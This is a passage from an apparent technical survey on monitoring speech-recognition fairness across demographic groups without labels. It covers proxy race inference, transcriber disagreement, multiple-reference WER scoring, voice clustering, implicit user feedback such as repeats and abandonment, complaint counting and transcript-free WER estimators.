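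Lenders in the United States have had the same problem for years, because the law generally bars them from asking for an applicant's race except on mortgage applications. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) gives an extreme example in which a lender approves everyone in a rich neighbourhood and rejects everyone in a poor one. The rich neighbourhood has 70 applicants from the advantaged race and 30 from the disadvantaged one, and the poor neighbourhood has the reverse. The true difference in approval rates is 40 percentage points, but an auditor who assigns everyone the majority race of their neighbourhood would measure it as 100.

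They then tested the approach on about 17 million real mortgage applications in which applicants had stated their race. Assigning race by neighbourhood generally exaggerated the differences in approval, and a stricter threshold exaggerated them more and excluded more people. When a neighbourhood needed a 90% majority to count, 63% of applicants had no assigned race, compared with 6.5% at 50%.

Chen and colleagues propose a weighted estimate that doesn't force anyone into one group. For speech, it would be

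estimated group WER = Σ pᵢ × errorsᵢ / Σ pᵢ × wordsᵢ,

where pᵢ is the group's share of the population in recording i's ZIP code. A recording from an area where 30% of people are members counts 0.3 towards the group and 0.7 towards everyone else. This is accurate if members and their neighbours have the same error rate on average. When members do worse than their neighbours, as speakers of a poorly recognised dialect would, it underestimates the gap. In the invented example, it gives 0.7 points in the first case and 0.2 in the second, when the true gaps are 4.6 and 4.0. On the mortgage data it was also too low.

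Surnames can improve the guess. Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which US regulators have used in lending cases, combines the two sources:

P(race | surname, area) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(area | race).

The formula assumes that surname and address are unrelated among people of the same race, but this assumption fails when relatives live near each other. Even fairly accurate guesses of race can distort an audit. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, compared inferred with self-reported race in North Carolina insurance data. Misclassification tends to make differences between groups look smaller, as it does with accent classifiers. But the errors also varied with an area's racial make-up and wealth, and could make a difference look larger instead.

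Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, prove that when outcomes are in one dataset and group membership is in another, no formula can generally recover the true gap between groups, because many different gaps usually fit the data equally well. Suppose that in one ZIP code 80% of users are members of the group and 15% of all requests fail. If every failure happened to a member, the members' failure rate would be 15/80, or about 19%. If every failure happened to somebody else, the rate would be zero for members and 75% for the others. The data fit both extremes and everything between them. Kallus and colleagues therefore recommend calculating the range of possible gaps. If the range excludes zero, there is a gap, though its exact size remains uncertain.

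ZIP codes are more useful as an alarm. If confidence scores fall in the 431 ZIP codes after an update but not elsewhere, the operator has a reason to transcribe recordings from those areas, regardless of who lives there.

### Disagreement between transcribers

Any WER also depends on the reference transcripts, and people also found it harder to transcribe speech from the groups the model failed on. At Amazon, three people independently transcribed each recording. If at least two versions matched, that version became the reference. If all three differed, a fourth person listened and chose one or wrote another.

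| | All three differ | One differs | All agree | Pairwise disagreement, as published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failing ZIP codes | 26.2% | 33.4% | 40.5% | 37.3% |
| Other ZIP codes | 16.9% | 32.2% | 51.0% | 27.6% |
| Failing voice clusters | 16.7% | 30.0% | 53.5% | 26.7% |
| Other voice clusters | 11.8% | 24.6% | 63.6% | 20.0% |

Pairwise disagreement is the chance that two randomly chosen transcribers wrote different things for the same recording. Three transcribers make three pairs. If all three versions differ, every pair disagrees, and if one differs, two pairs out of three do. So

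pairwise disagreement = share where all differ + ⅔ × share where one differs.

Dheram and colleagues give this formula, but their published figures match a weight of ⅓. With the correct weight, disagreement is still higher in the failing groups, at 48.5% against 38.4% for the ZIP codes and 36.7% against 28.2% for the clusters.

One person decided the reference transcript for a quarter of the recordings from the failing ZIP codes, so some of the 41.7% gap may come from transcribers' mistakes. Dheram and colleagues think the transcribers may not have heard enough speech from these groups, which would also explain the recogniser's difficulty.

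Transcribers can also disagree without mishearing anything. Heuser, Kendall and colleagues (2024), in *Quantification of stylistic differences in human- and ASR-produced transcripts*, collected four human transcripts of the same ten hours of African American English, one made by linguists and three by commercial transcribers. When they scored one transcript against another, as they would a recogniser's output, the WER was between 10% and 20%.

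The most common classifiable differences concerned how much to tidy up speech. A strictly verbatim transcript keeps every "um", repetition and false start, while others leave some out. The next most common concerned the dialect's grammar, which some transcribers changed to standard English. One company, Rev, instructs transcribers in its style guide to "use English grammar conventions" and also to preserve what the speaker said. These instructions conflict when a speaker uses the grammar of another variety. Grammar, contractions and verbatim style together accounted for just under 30% of the differences, so much of the disagreement remains unexplained.

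Heuser and colleagues had no recordings of other varieties for comparison, so their study can't show whether African American English produces more disagreement than usual. The Amazon figures are better evidence of unequal difficulty. The four transcripts do show how much a score can depend on the choice of reference. A recogniser's WER could change by 5% depending on which transcript they used, and Rev's recogniser scored better against transcripts by Rev's transcribers than against a competitor's.

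### Scoring against several transcripts

One remedy is to accept any reasonable transcript. In multiple-reference scoring, several people transcribe each recording, and an output counts as correct wherever it matches at least one of them. Suppose two people transcribe the same sentence, and a recogniser produces a third version:

| | Text |
|---|---|
| Transcriber 1 | she gonna call on Monday |
| Transcriber 2 | she is going to call Monday |
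| Recogniser | she is going to call on Monday |

The recogniser makes three errors against the first transcript's five words (60%) and one against the second's six (17%). A scorer that accepts either person's wording wherever the two transcripts differ allows "gonna" or "is going to", and "on" or nothing, so it finds no errors.

This method matters most for varieties without a standard spelling. For *WERd* (2017), Ali, Nakov and colleagues had five native speakers transcribe two hours of Egyptian Arabic broadcasts. Arabic speakers learn to write Modern Standard Arabic at school, and no authority regulates dialect spelling. An Egyptian can write the phrase for "I told him" in at least four ways, as one word or two. *Benchmarking Arabic Dialects for Math Problems* (2026) cites more than 20 spellings found online for one word meaning "he does not say it".

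The recogniser's WER was between 42.9% and 48.9% against each of the five transcripts, but 25.3% against all five together. Nearly half of its apparent errors therefore matched what at least one native speaker had written. The transcribers differed over spelling, filler words and whether to write names such as "BBC" in Arabic or Latin letters.

The drop was smaller in *Speech Recognition Challenge in the Wild* (2017), which also tested recognition of Egyptian Arabic. Using four transcripts instead of one lowered the average WER from 63.2% to 58.0%. The recogniser in that study made many more errors to begin with, and extra references can't reduce the error count when the output matches none of them.

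Five transcripts cost about five times as much as one, so Ali and colleagues also tried a cheaper method. Software collected 11 million pairs of alternative spellings from Arabic tweets, and a scorer accepted either spelling in a pair. This lowered the error rate against the first transcriber from 37.4% to 34.3% on a related measure, but about 8% of the matches the method accepted were wrong.

Another option is to count errors in letters instead of words. In *Sada-ASR* (2026), an Arabic recogniser had a higher WER than a competitor on Lebanese speech (25.0% against 23.1%) but a lower character error rate (10.9% against 11.8%), partly because the recogniser wrote some Lebanese words in their standard Arabic forms. Changing one or two letters makes the whole word count as an error in WER but adds little to the character error rate.

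Spelling is less of a problem in English, but transcription style still has a large effect on WER. McNamara, del Río Fernández and colleagues (2024), in *Style-agnostic evaluation of ASR using multiple reference transcripts*, tested OpenAI's commercial recogniser on podcasts in American English. Its WER was 11.2% against a verbatim transcript, 9.6% against a lightly edited one and 5.5% against the two combined. Rules that removed fillers and repeated words lowered the verbatim figure only to 9.2%.

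Extra references can only lower the score, as long as the scorer finds the best match. If R is the set of acceptable transcripts,

multiple-reference WER = the smallest WER against any transcript in R,

and adding transcripts to R can't raise a minimum. Some of the additions may be nonsense, though. Combining two transcripts creates sentences that neither person wrote, such as "she gonna call Monday" in the example above. That one is harmless, but McNamara and colleagues found that mixing word by word allowed many implausible sentences. They therefore mixed whole phrases instead. They also calculated the WER on only the words where both transcripts agreed, which was 4.4% for the same recogniser.

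An operator comparing subgroups needs the same number of reference transcripts per recording for each group. If one group's recordings have five transcripts each and another's have one, the first group's WER will look better for that reason alone. Adding references partway through a monitoring period would also make WER look better, and could hide a real decline.

Spelling may not always explain a high error rate. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) tested eleven dictation systems on Emirati Arabic and found word error rates of 49% to 62% at their default settings. It attributes them mainly to poor recognition, though spelling may account for part of them.

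### Voice clusters since 2022

Later researchers have mostly used voice clusters to train better recognisers rather than to monitor deployed ones. *Improving Fairness and Robustness in End-to-End Speech Recognition Through Unsupervised Clustering* (Veliche and Fung, 2023) describes work at Meta, where privacy rules prevented the researchers from using ZIP codes or computing embeddings of assistant users' voices. They instead clustered public Facebook videos, again into 50 clusters, and gave the recogniser the cluster number as an extra input during training. At test time, they labelled every recording's cluster "unknown". WER on voice commands fell for every accent and ethnic group they tested, but the gap between Black and white speakers stayed at 2.5 points.

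Veliche and Fung also plotted test recordings with the speakers' own labels to see which voices lay close together. Men and women separated most clearly. Native speakers from outside the United States separated from non-native speakers, but regional American accents overlapped, as did many ethnic groups. They concluded that geography and ethnicity are poor indicators of accent. Another possible reason for the overlap is that the network had learned to tell celebrities apart, most of them American, and so may not register regional accents well.

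That possibility matters for monitoring because a cluster only reveals a failing group if its members are clustered together. If k-means spread the speakers of one accent evenly over all 50 clusters, a rise in their errors would change each cluster's WER as little as it changes the overall average.

Herron, Colagrande and colleagues (2026), in *How to get the best and fairest performance out of your ASR*, found no significant difference between an embedding designed for accents and an ordinary speaker embedding. They used clusters to adapt recognisers by adding a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers, to the model's internal calculations. On smart-speaker commands from 1,038 people, Whisper's small model got 3.9% of characters wrong without steering, 2.9% with one vector for the whole collection, 2.8% with vectors trained on people who shared the speaker's dialect label, and 2.7% with vectors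 for 100 voice clusters. Most of the improvement therefore came without grouping speakers. In a smaller collection of 24 second-language speakers, labels for first language worked better than clusters.

Clusters can also replace demographic labels in methods that reduce bias during training. Jahan, Thebaud and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Speech Recognition*, did this with three recognisers and report a significant reduction in racial bias. Alonzo-Canul, Lecouteux and Portet (2025), in *Vers l'apprentissage de modèles auto-supervisés de reconnaissance automatique de la parole*, clustered recordings by simple measurements of the sound instead of speaker embeddings. Training on a cluster with about half of the English Common Voice recordings gave a WER of about 21%, compared with 24% for a random half. Such measurements also reflect the microphone and the room, so the lower WER may be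 partly due to cleaner recordings in the cluster.

To detect a decline over time, an operator would have to keep the embedding network and the cluster centres fixed. If it reran k-means every month, cluster 12 in June could contain different people from cluster 12 in January, and a change in its WER might reflect only the new membership. New users would still join the fixed clusters, so the operator should also track each cluster's size and how far its members lie from the centre. If that distance grows, the service has probably attracted voices unlike those in the original data. A new version of the recogniser may also give everyone higher or lower confidence scores. Running the old and new versions on the same recordings would show whether confidence had fallen further in some clusters than in others.

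## Voice assistant users: repeated requests, corrections and abandonment as signals

When a voice assistant gets a request wrong, the person who made it usually reacts. They say it again, type it instead, or give up. Researchers call such reactions implicit feedback, because they can reveal dissatisfaction without anyone asking about it. An assistant's logs record many of them at no extra cost, and they come from the one person who knows what the request was. Park, Li and colleagues (2020), in *A Scalable Framework for Learning From Implicit User Feedback*, list several that Amazon can look for in Alexa's logs, including rephrasing, interrupting and phrases such as "I said". Every signal has other possible explanations or weaknesses:

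| What the user does | Why it may mislead |
|---|---|
| Repeats or rephrases the request | They want something slightly different |
| Interrupts or cancels the answer | They have already heard what they needed |
| Says "no" or "I said" | The recogniser has to get these words right too |
| Switches to typing | They have walked into a meeting |
| Edits a dictated message | They changed their mind, or left some errors in |
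| Complains | The problem is the price or the app |
| Stops using the assistant | They bought a different device |

Park and colleagues call this feedback noisy, and say that it is harder to use for rare cases, where there is little data.

### Checking the signals against recordings

In *Predicting Causes of Reformulation in Intelligent Assistants*, Sano, Kaji and Sassano (2017) studied why users make similar requests in succession, using 1,000 pairs of such requests from a commercial Japanese assistant. One of the assistant's developers listened to the first request in each pair and judged what, if anything, had gone wrong. The speech recogniser had made a mistake in 31.7% of pairs. In 17.3%, the assistant had the right words but misunderstood them. Nothing had gone wrong in 38.7%, as when a user said "Turn on Wi-Fi" and later "Turn off Wi-Fi".

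Switching from voice to typing was a rarer but more specific signal. It happened in 5.4% of the pairs with a recognition error and 1.3% of those without one. By these percentages, about two-thirds of the switches followed a recognition error, but there were only about 25 switches.

Sano and colleagues excluded pairs whose texts were identical or differed by more than half. This is a sensible way to find rephrased requests, but a monitor that applied it to the recogniser's output would miss some of the worst failures. If someone repeats a request and the recogniser makes the same mistake, the two texts are identical. If the first attempt is transcribed as gibberish, the texts have little in common. Both failures probably happen more often to speakers of a poorly recognised dialect than to other people.

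Shokouhi, Ozertem and Craswell (2016), in *Did You Say U2 or YouTube?*, studied voice searches on Microsoft's Bing and used the queries that users typed as corrections as free transcripts of what they had said. One user asked for "different kinds of graphs". Bing searched for "different kind of girl" and then twice for "different kinds of grass", and the user typed the query 26 seconds after starting. When a user spent at least 30 seconds on a search result, the researchers assumed that the speech recogniser's text was acceptable.

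Researchers compared 1,000 typed corrections with transcripts by five people per recording. The correction matched the human consensus exactly in 54% of cases. After examining the disagreements, the researchers judged the correction at least as good as the consensus in 90%. In one recording, the user wanted Haegele's Bakery in Philadelphia, but all five transcribers wrote "hagie lee's bakery".

However, 48% of voice searches had neither a long enough click nor a usable correction. The researchers accepted a correction only if it was already on the recogniser's list of possible transcripts, which excluded speech the recogniser got completely wrong.

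Scores based on behaviour can also disagree with scores based on human transcripts. Shokouhi and colleagues trained a system to choose among the recogniser's candidates. Its word error rate was 40% lower than Bing's existing recogniser's when measured against users' behaviour, but 7% higher on 1,327 searches with human transcripts. The 7% increase was not statistically significant, but the system ranked the correct text significantly lower among the candidates. An operator who relies on behavioural labels should therefore have people transcribe some of the same recordings.

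Amazon has used these signals to correct errors automatically. *Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI Agents* (Ponnusamy, Roshan Ghias and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that learns from how Alexa users rephrase failed requests. In live tests, it reduced the rate of failed interactions by more than 30%. *Self-Aware Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI* (2022) reports reductions of up to 31% in 11 markets for a later version, which learned from logs in which another model had predicted which interactions had failed. If people in one group react to errors in ways that such a model does not recognise, it will undercount their failures. Park and colleagues' system also concentrates on repeated failures that affect users in general, so it may discard a small group's failures.

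### Two groups with the same repeat rate

The share of failures that people bother to correct can differ between groups. In this invented example, nobody repeats a request that succeeded:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Requests that fail | 10% | 20% |
| Failures after which the user repeats the request | 60% | 30% |
| Overall repeat rate | 6% | 6% |

The assistant fails group B twice as often, but both groups have the same repeat rate. If people in group B repeated themselves after only 20% of failures, their repeat rate would be 4%, and they would appear to get better service than group A.

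In practice, people also repeat some requests that succeeded. If f is the failure rate, r the chance of a repeat after a failure and s the chance of one after a success, then

repeat rate = f × r + (1 − f) × s.

The operator observes only the left-hand side. It can't work out f without knowing r and s for each group, and measuring those requires transcripts.

Groups also make different requests. *Auditing Search Engines for Differential Satisfaction Across Demographics* (Mehrotra, Sharma and colleagues, 2017) studied two weeks of typed Bing searches by four million people who had stated their age and gender. Older users reformulated their searches less often, but this may not mean that Bing served them better. They were more likely to be looking for a particular website (30%, against 13% of younger users), and such searches are easy to satisfy. Most of the difference between age groups disappeared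 when the paper compared only people who had entered the same query, seen the same results and settled on the same page.

A voice assistant's operator could similarly compare groups on one common command, such as setting a timer. This removes differences in what people ask for, but not in how readily they repeat themselves. It also leaves out unusual requests and can discard much of the data, as when Mehrotra and colleagues' matching reduced 32 million page views to 1.2 million.

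### How people respond to recognition errors

For *I don't Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive* (2021), Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues asked 30 African American users of Google's voice products to keep a diary for two weeks. Twenty-eight said they changed the way they spoke so that the technology would understand them. Errors frustrated 23. Most blamed the technology, but five blamed the way they had spoken. Some gave up on voice and did the task by hand, for example by opening the timer app. The researchers recruited only people who already believed that how they spoke caused errors, so these figures don't show how common such reactions are among African Americans generally.

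Liang and Wassink (2026), in *This Wasn't Made for Me*, surveyed 215 speakers of under-represented varieties in four parts of the United States. Among other questions, they asked what people did when a device failed to recognise their speech:

| Site | Participants | Main groups | Repeat the request | Stop using the technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 86 | Black | 87% | 48% |
| Gulf Coast | 61 | Black and French Creole | 75% | 36% |
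| Miami Beach | 43 | Caribbean and Latino | 84% | 56% |
| Tucson | 25 | Native American | 84% | 80% |

Similar shares of people at each site said they repeat themselves, but the share who said they stop using the technology ranged from 36% to 80%. The researchers recruited regular users of voice technology, so "stop" may not mean for good, and the survey would have missed anyone who had abandoned it completely. The survey also had no comparison group of mainstream American English speakers, who presumably repeat themselves and give up sometimes too.

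Many participants understood that the designers had not considered them, and still blamed themselves. One person in Atlanta said, "I feel inadequate speaking my own first language." The Gulf Coast participants expressed the most self-blame and were also the most likely to keep using the technology. A low abandonment rate is therefore weak evidence that a service works well for a group. People who think an error is their own fault also have little reason to report it.

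Users who change how they speak also change the recordings. One Gulf Coast participant described using a "white voice" with Apple's Siri. If this works, the logs show only a success, as they would have when Halcyon Lawrence imitated an American accent. Even if Apple transcribed the recording, it would be measuring the word error rate for the voice the participant uses with Siri rather than their usual voice.

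Users' reactions also change over time. In *A Method and Analysis to Elicit User-reported Problems in Intelligent Everyday Applications* (2020), people who had trouble with Google Assistant first adjusted how they spoke, then tried typing, and in some cases stopped using a feature or the whole assistant. Their repeat rate could therefore fall even if the recogniser had not improved. Users may also have little reason to keep trying. In *Situated Understanding of Errors in Older Adults' Interactions with Voice Assistants* (2024), a month-long study in people's homes, participants resolved only about a third of speech recognition errors.

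The assistant's wording may also affect the repeat rate. Carnegie Mellon University's *Researchers seek to reduce harm to multicultural users of voice assistants* describes a proposal for assistants to explain errors without blaming the user. If such a message encouraged people to try again, the repeat rate would rise even if recognition had not changed.

### When the worst-served users leave

Suppose a group has 1,000 users who all make the same number of requests. For half of them 10% of requests fail, and for the other half 30% do, so the group's failure rate is 20%. If three-quarters of the badly served half leave, 500 people with a 10% rate and 125 with a 30% rate remain. The group's failure rate falls to 14%, although the recogniser has not changed. Human transcripts of live recordings would show this false improvement too.

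Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, model the process in rounds:

users next round = users now × share who stay + new users.

In one version, the share of a group's users who leave each round equals the group's error rate. If that rate stays fixed, the group's size settles at the number of new users per round divided by the error rate. With 1,000 new users per round, a group with 10% errors levels off at 10,000 users and a group with 20% errors at 5,000.

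Retraining on the remaining users' data can make the model even worse for a group that is losing users, because the shrinking group has less influence on the model. Hashimoto and colleagues simulated two groups that began with equal numbers and similar accuracy. By chance, one group came to have slightly less data than the other. Each retrained model then favoured the larger group a little more, and after 500 rounds almost nobody from the smaller group was left. *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019) finds the same kind of self-reinforcing loss of users in its own model.

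There is less evidence from real people. Hashimoto and colleagues paid people to copy out tweets using an autocomplete system, then asked whether they would keep using it. For tweets in African American English, estimated retention was 70% with ordinary training and 85% with a method that gives more weight to badly predicted examples. But these estimates relied on stated intentions, and participants copied assigned tweets regardless of their own dialect.

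An operator can partly correct for departures by tracking everyone who was active in a given month, such as January, and counting how many are still active each month. It should also weight each group's failure rate by the group's share of January's users. In the example above, giving each half its original weight brings the rate back to 20%. Reweighting works only while some of the badly served users remain. After that, the operator would have to find former users and invite them to a targeted audit.

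### Complaints

Complaints are rare, but they can be much more specific than a repeat rate. One of Liang and Wassink's participants said that Siri called the wrong person when they asked for contacts whose names had Black cultural roots. An operator that received this complaint could record a list of such names and test the assistant on them the same week.

Complaints can also reveal a pattern if somebody counts them by group. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) argues that many reporting systems deal with each case separately and so have little effect beyond it. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, work out what the counts can prove. Let β be a group's share of complaints divided by its share of users. Let b be the most by which the group's number of complaints per failure could exceed the average. Then

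group's failure rate / average failure rate ≥ β / b.

If a group makes up 2% of users and files 3.5% of complaints, β is 3.5/2 = 1.75. If its members are at most 25% more likely than average to complain about a failure, b is 1.25, and their failure rate is at least 1.75/1.25 = 1.4 times the average.

Dai and colleagues tested the approach on US reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after COVID-19 vaccination. They looked for age and sex groups with more than twice their expected share of reports. Depending on the statistical test, they could have identified men aged 18 to 29 as such a group after 34 to 69 reports, between late February and late March 2021. They already knew which side effect to look for, so the result shows how quickly counting reports can identify an affected group once somebody suspects a problem.

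Excess complaints from a group are much stronger evidence of a problem than their absence is of good performance. If a group has twice the average failure rate but complains about failures half as readily, its share of complaints equals its share of users, and comparing the two shares does not reveal the problem. The comparison also requires each group's share of users, which the operator could estimate from ZIP codes or voice clusters.

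### Sudden changes within a group

Behaviour is more useful for comparing a group with its own recent past, because the group's habits probably change more slowly than software does. Suppose an update makes the assistant worse for group B:

| | Before the update | First week after | Three months after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests that fail | 20% | 30% | 30% |
| Failures after which the user repeats the request | 30% | 30% | 20% |
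| Overall repeat rate | 6% | 9% | 6% |

In the first week, failures and repeats both rise by half. Three months later, people have learned that repeating seldom helps, so the repeat rate is back to normal even though the failure rate is still 30%. The operator should therefore investigate a jump in the repeat rate promptly and not treat a later fall as proof of recovery.

The amount of data makes such jumps easy to detect. If a service handles a million requests a day and group B makes 2% of them, the group makes 20,000 requests a day. If those requests were independent, the standard error of a 6% repeat rate would be about 0.17 percentage points. The real uncertainty is larger because some people make many requests, but a three-point rise would still be obvious within days.

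A football final or a school holiday can also change how people use an assistant. To rule out such events as the cause, the operator can give the new version to a random half of each group's users and keep the old version for the rest. The two halves should have similar habits, so a higher repeat rate in the half with the new version suggests that the update caused it. Where group labels are missing, the operator could compare each account's repeat rate with its own history and look for what the accounts with the largest increases have in common.

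When a signal rises sharply for one group, someone still has to listen to that group's recordings to find the cause. The sample should include requests that users did not repeat, since transcribing only the repeated ones would give a biased error rate.

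## Predicting word error rate without a transcript

A repeated request suggests that something went wrong, but it doesn't show how many words the speech recogniser got wrong. Some researchers estimate that number by training a second model, an estimator, to predict the word error rate (WER) of each transcript. The procedure is roughly this:

1. Run the recogniser on recordings that already have reference transcripts, and calculate the WER of each utterance.
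2. Train the estimator to predict that WER from the recording, the recogniser's output or both.
3. Run the estimator on live recordings and average its predictions.

Only the first step needs reference transcripts. Researchers usually grade an estimator with two figures. The root mean square error (RMSE) is the typical size of its mistakes,

RMSE = √( average of (estimated WER − true WER)² ),

where the average runs over utterances. The correlation, which lies between −1 and 1, measures how closely the estimates rise and fall with the true values.

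### Building an estimator

Ali and Renals (2020), in *Word Error Rate Estimation Without ASR Output*, built an estimator called e-WER2 for Arabic news broadcasts. It takes up to four inputs: measurements of the sound, a sequence of speech sounds from a separate phoneme recogniser, the words in the transcript, and internal figures such as the likelihood the recogniser gave to those words. A neural network processes each input separately, then combines the results into one predicted WER per sentence. Ali and Renals trained it on ten hours of Al Jazeera programmes to make the squared error as small as possible. They tested it on 1,400 sentences from other broadcasters, for which the true overall WER was 28.5%:

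| Inputs | RMSE | Correlation | Estimated overall WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, phonemes, words, internal figures | 18 points | 0.81 | 27.7% |
| Sound, phonemes, words | 20 points | 0.72 | 22.4% |
| Sound, phonemes | 24 points | 0.56 | 30.9% |

The last version doesn't use the recogniser's output, so in effect it predicts how difficult a recording is. It is useless for checking an update because it would give the same estimate for the old recogniser and the new one.

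Later estimators use large models pretrained on unlabelled speech and text. *Fast Word Error Rate Estimation Using Self-Supervised Representations for Speech and Text* (Park, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduces one called Fe-WER. A speech model, HuBERT, turns each short slice of audio into 1,024 numbers, and Fe-WER averages these over the recording. It does the same for the pieces of the transcript, using a text model, XLM-R. A small network then estimates a WER between 0 and 100% from the 2,048 averages.

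They trained Fe-WER on 200 hours of TED talks that Whisper had transcribed, again with the true WER of each utterance as the target. On 842 utterances from the collection's test set, it had an RMSE of 9.2 points and a correlation of 0.89. It processed 87 minutes of audio in 5.4 seconds. At that speed, one graphics processor could score 10,000 hours of speech in about ten hours.

An estimator trained on one recogniser's mistakes may be less accurate on another's. *Automatic Speech Recognition System-Independent Word Error Rate Estimation* (Park, Chen and Hain, 2024) found that the estimates of a model trained on Whisper's transcripts of TED talks had a correlation of 0.88 with the actual word error rate on Whisper's output, but only 0.54 on an older recogniser's. An operator that updates its recogniser should therefore retrain the estimator, and can do so using the new version's output on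 the old labelled recordings.

Park, Chen and Hain tried to avoid this by simulating the mistakes. They kept Fe-WER's design but made its training transcripts by damaging correct ones. A program deleted some words at random, replaced others with similar-sounding ones ("brief" for "grief") and inserted extra words, aiming for WERs of 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%. They tested the result on transcripts from five real recognisers:

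| Test recordings | RMSE, simulated errors | RMSE, Whisper's errors | Correlation, simulated errors | Correlation, Whisper's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TED talks | 14.0 points | 13.5 points | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| Meetings | 28.2 points | 36.2 points | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| Phone calls | 26.5 points | 35.8 points | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| Newspaper text read aloud | 21.8 points | 27.3 points | 0.36 | 0.26 |

Simulated errors helped with unfamiliar kinds of recording, although estimators trained on three of the other recognisers did even better on the newspaper text. Simulation makes an estimator less dependent on one recogniser, but it does not add new voices to the training set, whose audio still came from TED speakers.

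### A high correlation with a wrong average

An operator monitoring a group needs its average WER, and a high correlation doesn't guarantee that the estimated average is right. If every estimate were eight points too low, the correlation would be unaffected. The version of e-WER2 that used the transcript's words correlated better than the version without them, but its overall estimate was off by 6.1 points, compared with 2.4 for the other version. An earlier estimator by the same researchers had a correlation of only 0.66 and an RMSE of 35 points, yet its overall estimate, 28.6%, was almost exactly right. *Multilingual Word Error Rate Estimation* (2023), which describes e-WER2's successor, nevertheless uses correlation as its main measure.

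The level of the estimates depends partly on the WERs in the training data. When Park, Chen and Hain trained only on simulated WERs of 2% to 20%, the RMSE was 10.9 points on the newspaper recordings, whose true WER averaged 11%. When they trained on simulated WERs of 82% to 100%, it was 45.9 points. The correlation changed much less, from 0.45 to 0.37. They got the best results when the training WER was close to the test WER, but an operator would have to know a group's approximate WER to choose such training data, and would then have little need for the estimator.

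Suppose an estimator has learned mostly from one variety of English, on which the recogniser's WER was around 9%. It has seen few examples of how another group's pronunciation leads to errors, so its estimates for that group stay close to what was typical in training. Here are five of the group's utterances:

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True WER | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 20% |
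| Estimated WER | 6% | 9% | 12% | 15% | 18% | 12% |

The estimates rank the utterances perfectly, and the correlation is exactly 1. But the operator would think the recogniser gets 12% of the group's words wrong when it actually gets 20% wrong. More data would not help, because averaging over 10,000 utterances removes most of the random error but still leaves the estimate eight points too low.

The usual test figures would not show this either. The group's RMSE is 12.7 points, but if the RMSE for everyone else is 9 points and the group makes up 2% of utterances, the overall RMSE is 9.1 points.

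Fe-WER's estimates also tend towards the middle. It predicted WERs above 20% less often than they occurred, and it overestimated the WER of one speaker whom Whisper transcribed very well.

A biased estimator may still detect a change. If an update had raised the group's WER from 10% to 20%, the average estimate would have risen from 9% to 12%. That understates the increase, but a three-point rise is easy to see with thousands of recordings. This works only if the estimator stays biased in the same way, and a new recogniser version can change the bias. A few transcripts from the group can correct the average, which is why *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (Vadlamani, Chang and colleagues, 2026) combines a predictor from another domain with local labels.

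### Tests on accented speech

There appear to be no published results by accent or dialect for e-WER2, Fe-WER or the simulated-error estimator. The closest test is of a different estimator, described in *On the Robust Approximation of ASR Metrics* (Waheed, Atwany and colleagues, 2025). This method runs a second, high-quality recogniser on the same audio and counts the differences between the two transcripts, treating the second as the reference. It also measures how similar the recording and the transcript are in a shared numerical representation of speech and text. A regression then estimates the error count from these two figures.

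Waheed and colleagues tried the method on about 40 recognisers. One of the test sets was accented English from the European Parliament:

| Recogniser | True WER | Estimated WER |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA canary-1b | 23.2% | 12.1% |
| data2vec large | 21.4% | 26.5% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 19.2% | 18.1% |
| NVIDIA parakeet-tdt-1.1b | 17.9% | 10.2% |
| Distil-Whisper large-v3 | 14.8% | 14.0% |

The estimates for the two Whisper models are good, but the estimate for canary-1b is 11.1 points too low (the paper's text gives the difference as 1.1, apparently by mistake), and the one for data2vec is 5.1 points too high. For accented speakers, the estimates favor canary-1b over data2vec by a wide margin, so an operator relying on them would choose canary-1b, although data2vec made slightly fewer errors.

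The method underestimated the WER of all 11 NVIDIA recognisers on this set, possibly because the second recogniser also came from NVIDIA and made some of the same mistakes. Waheed and colleagues chose the second recogniser for its average accuracy, and NVIDIA's models were among the most accurate on several of their test sets.

Because the test set pools different accents, it can't show whether the estimates are worse for some accents than for others. Waheed and colleagues say they did not examine gender, age or non-native speech. An operator who wants to use one of these estimators for subgroups would first have to check it on transcribed speech from each group.

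### Word confidence

Many recognisers already give a confidence score for each word, so using it takes almost no extra work. *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces* (Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann, 2025) tested how well low confidence identifies wrong words, running nine recognisers on 90 three-minute English recordings. It used the best confidence threshold for each transcript, which can't be found without knowing which words are wrong. Even so, only 41% to 55% of the words below the threshold were wrong, depending on the recogniser, and only 36% to 64% of all wrong words fell below it.

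These figures leave out 7,489 words that the recognisers omitted, because an omitted word has no score. If a recogniser starts dropping words from one group's speech, the confidence of the remaining words may not change.

Kuhn and colleagues also asked 36 German speakers to correct transcripts while listening to the recording once. Their corrections reduced the WER by an average of 47% when the software underlined no words, 48% when it underlined about 4% of the words as doubtful, and 45% when it underlined more. None of the differences was significant.

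Confidence averaged over a whole recording was more informative. Recordings with lower average confidence tended to have higher WERs, with rank correlations between −0.42 and −0.88. But average confidence did not reliably indicate the WER itself. Google's recogniser was overconfident, with an average confidence of 94% and a WER of 24%, while AssemblyAI's had an average confidence of 92% and a WER of 6%. Whisper was underconfident in the Fe-WER tests, where its average confidence implied a WER of 33% but the true figure was 10.9%.

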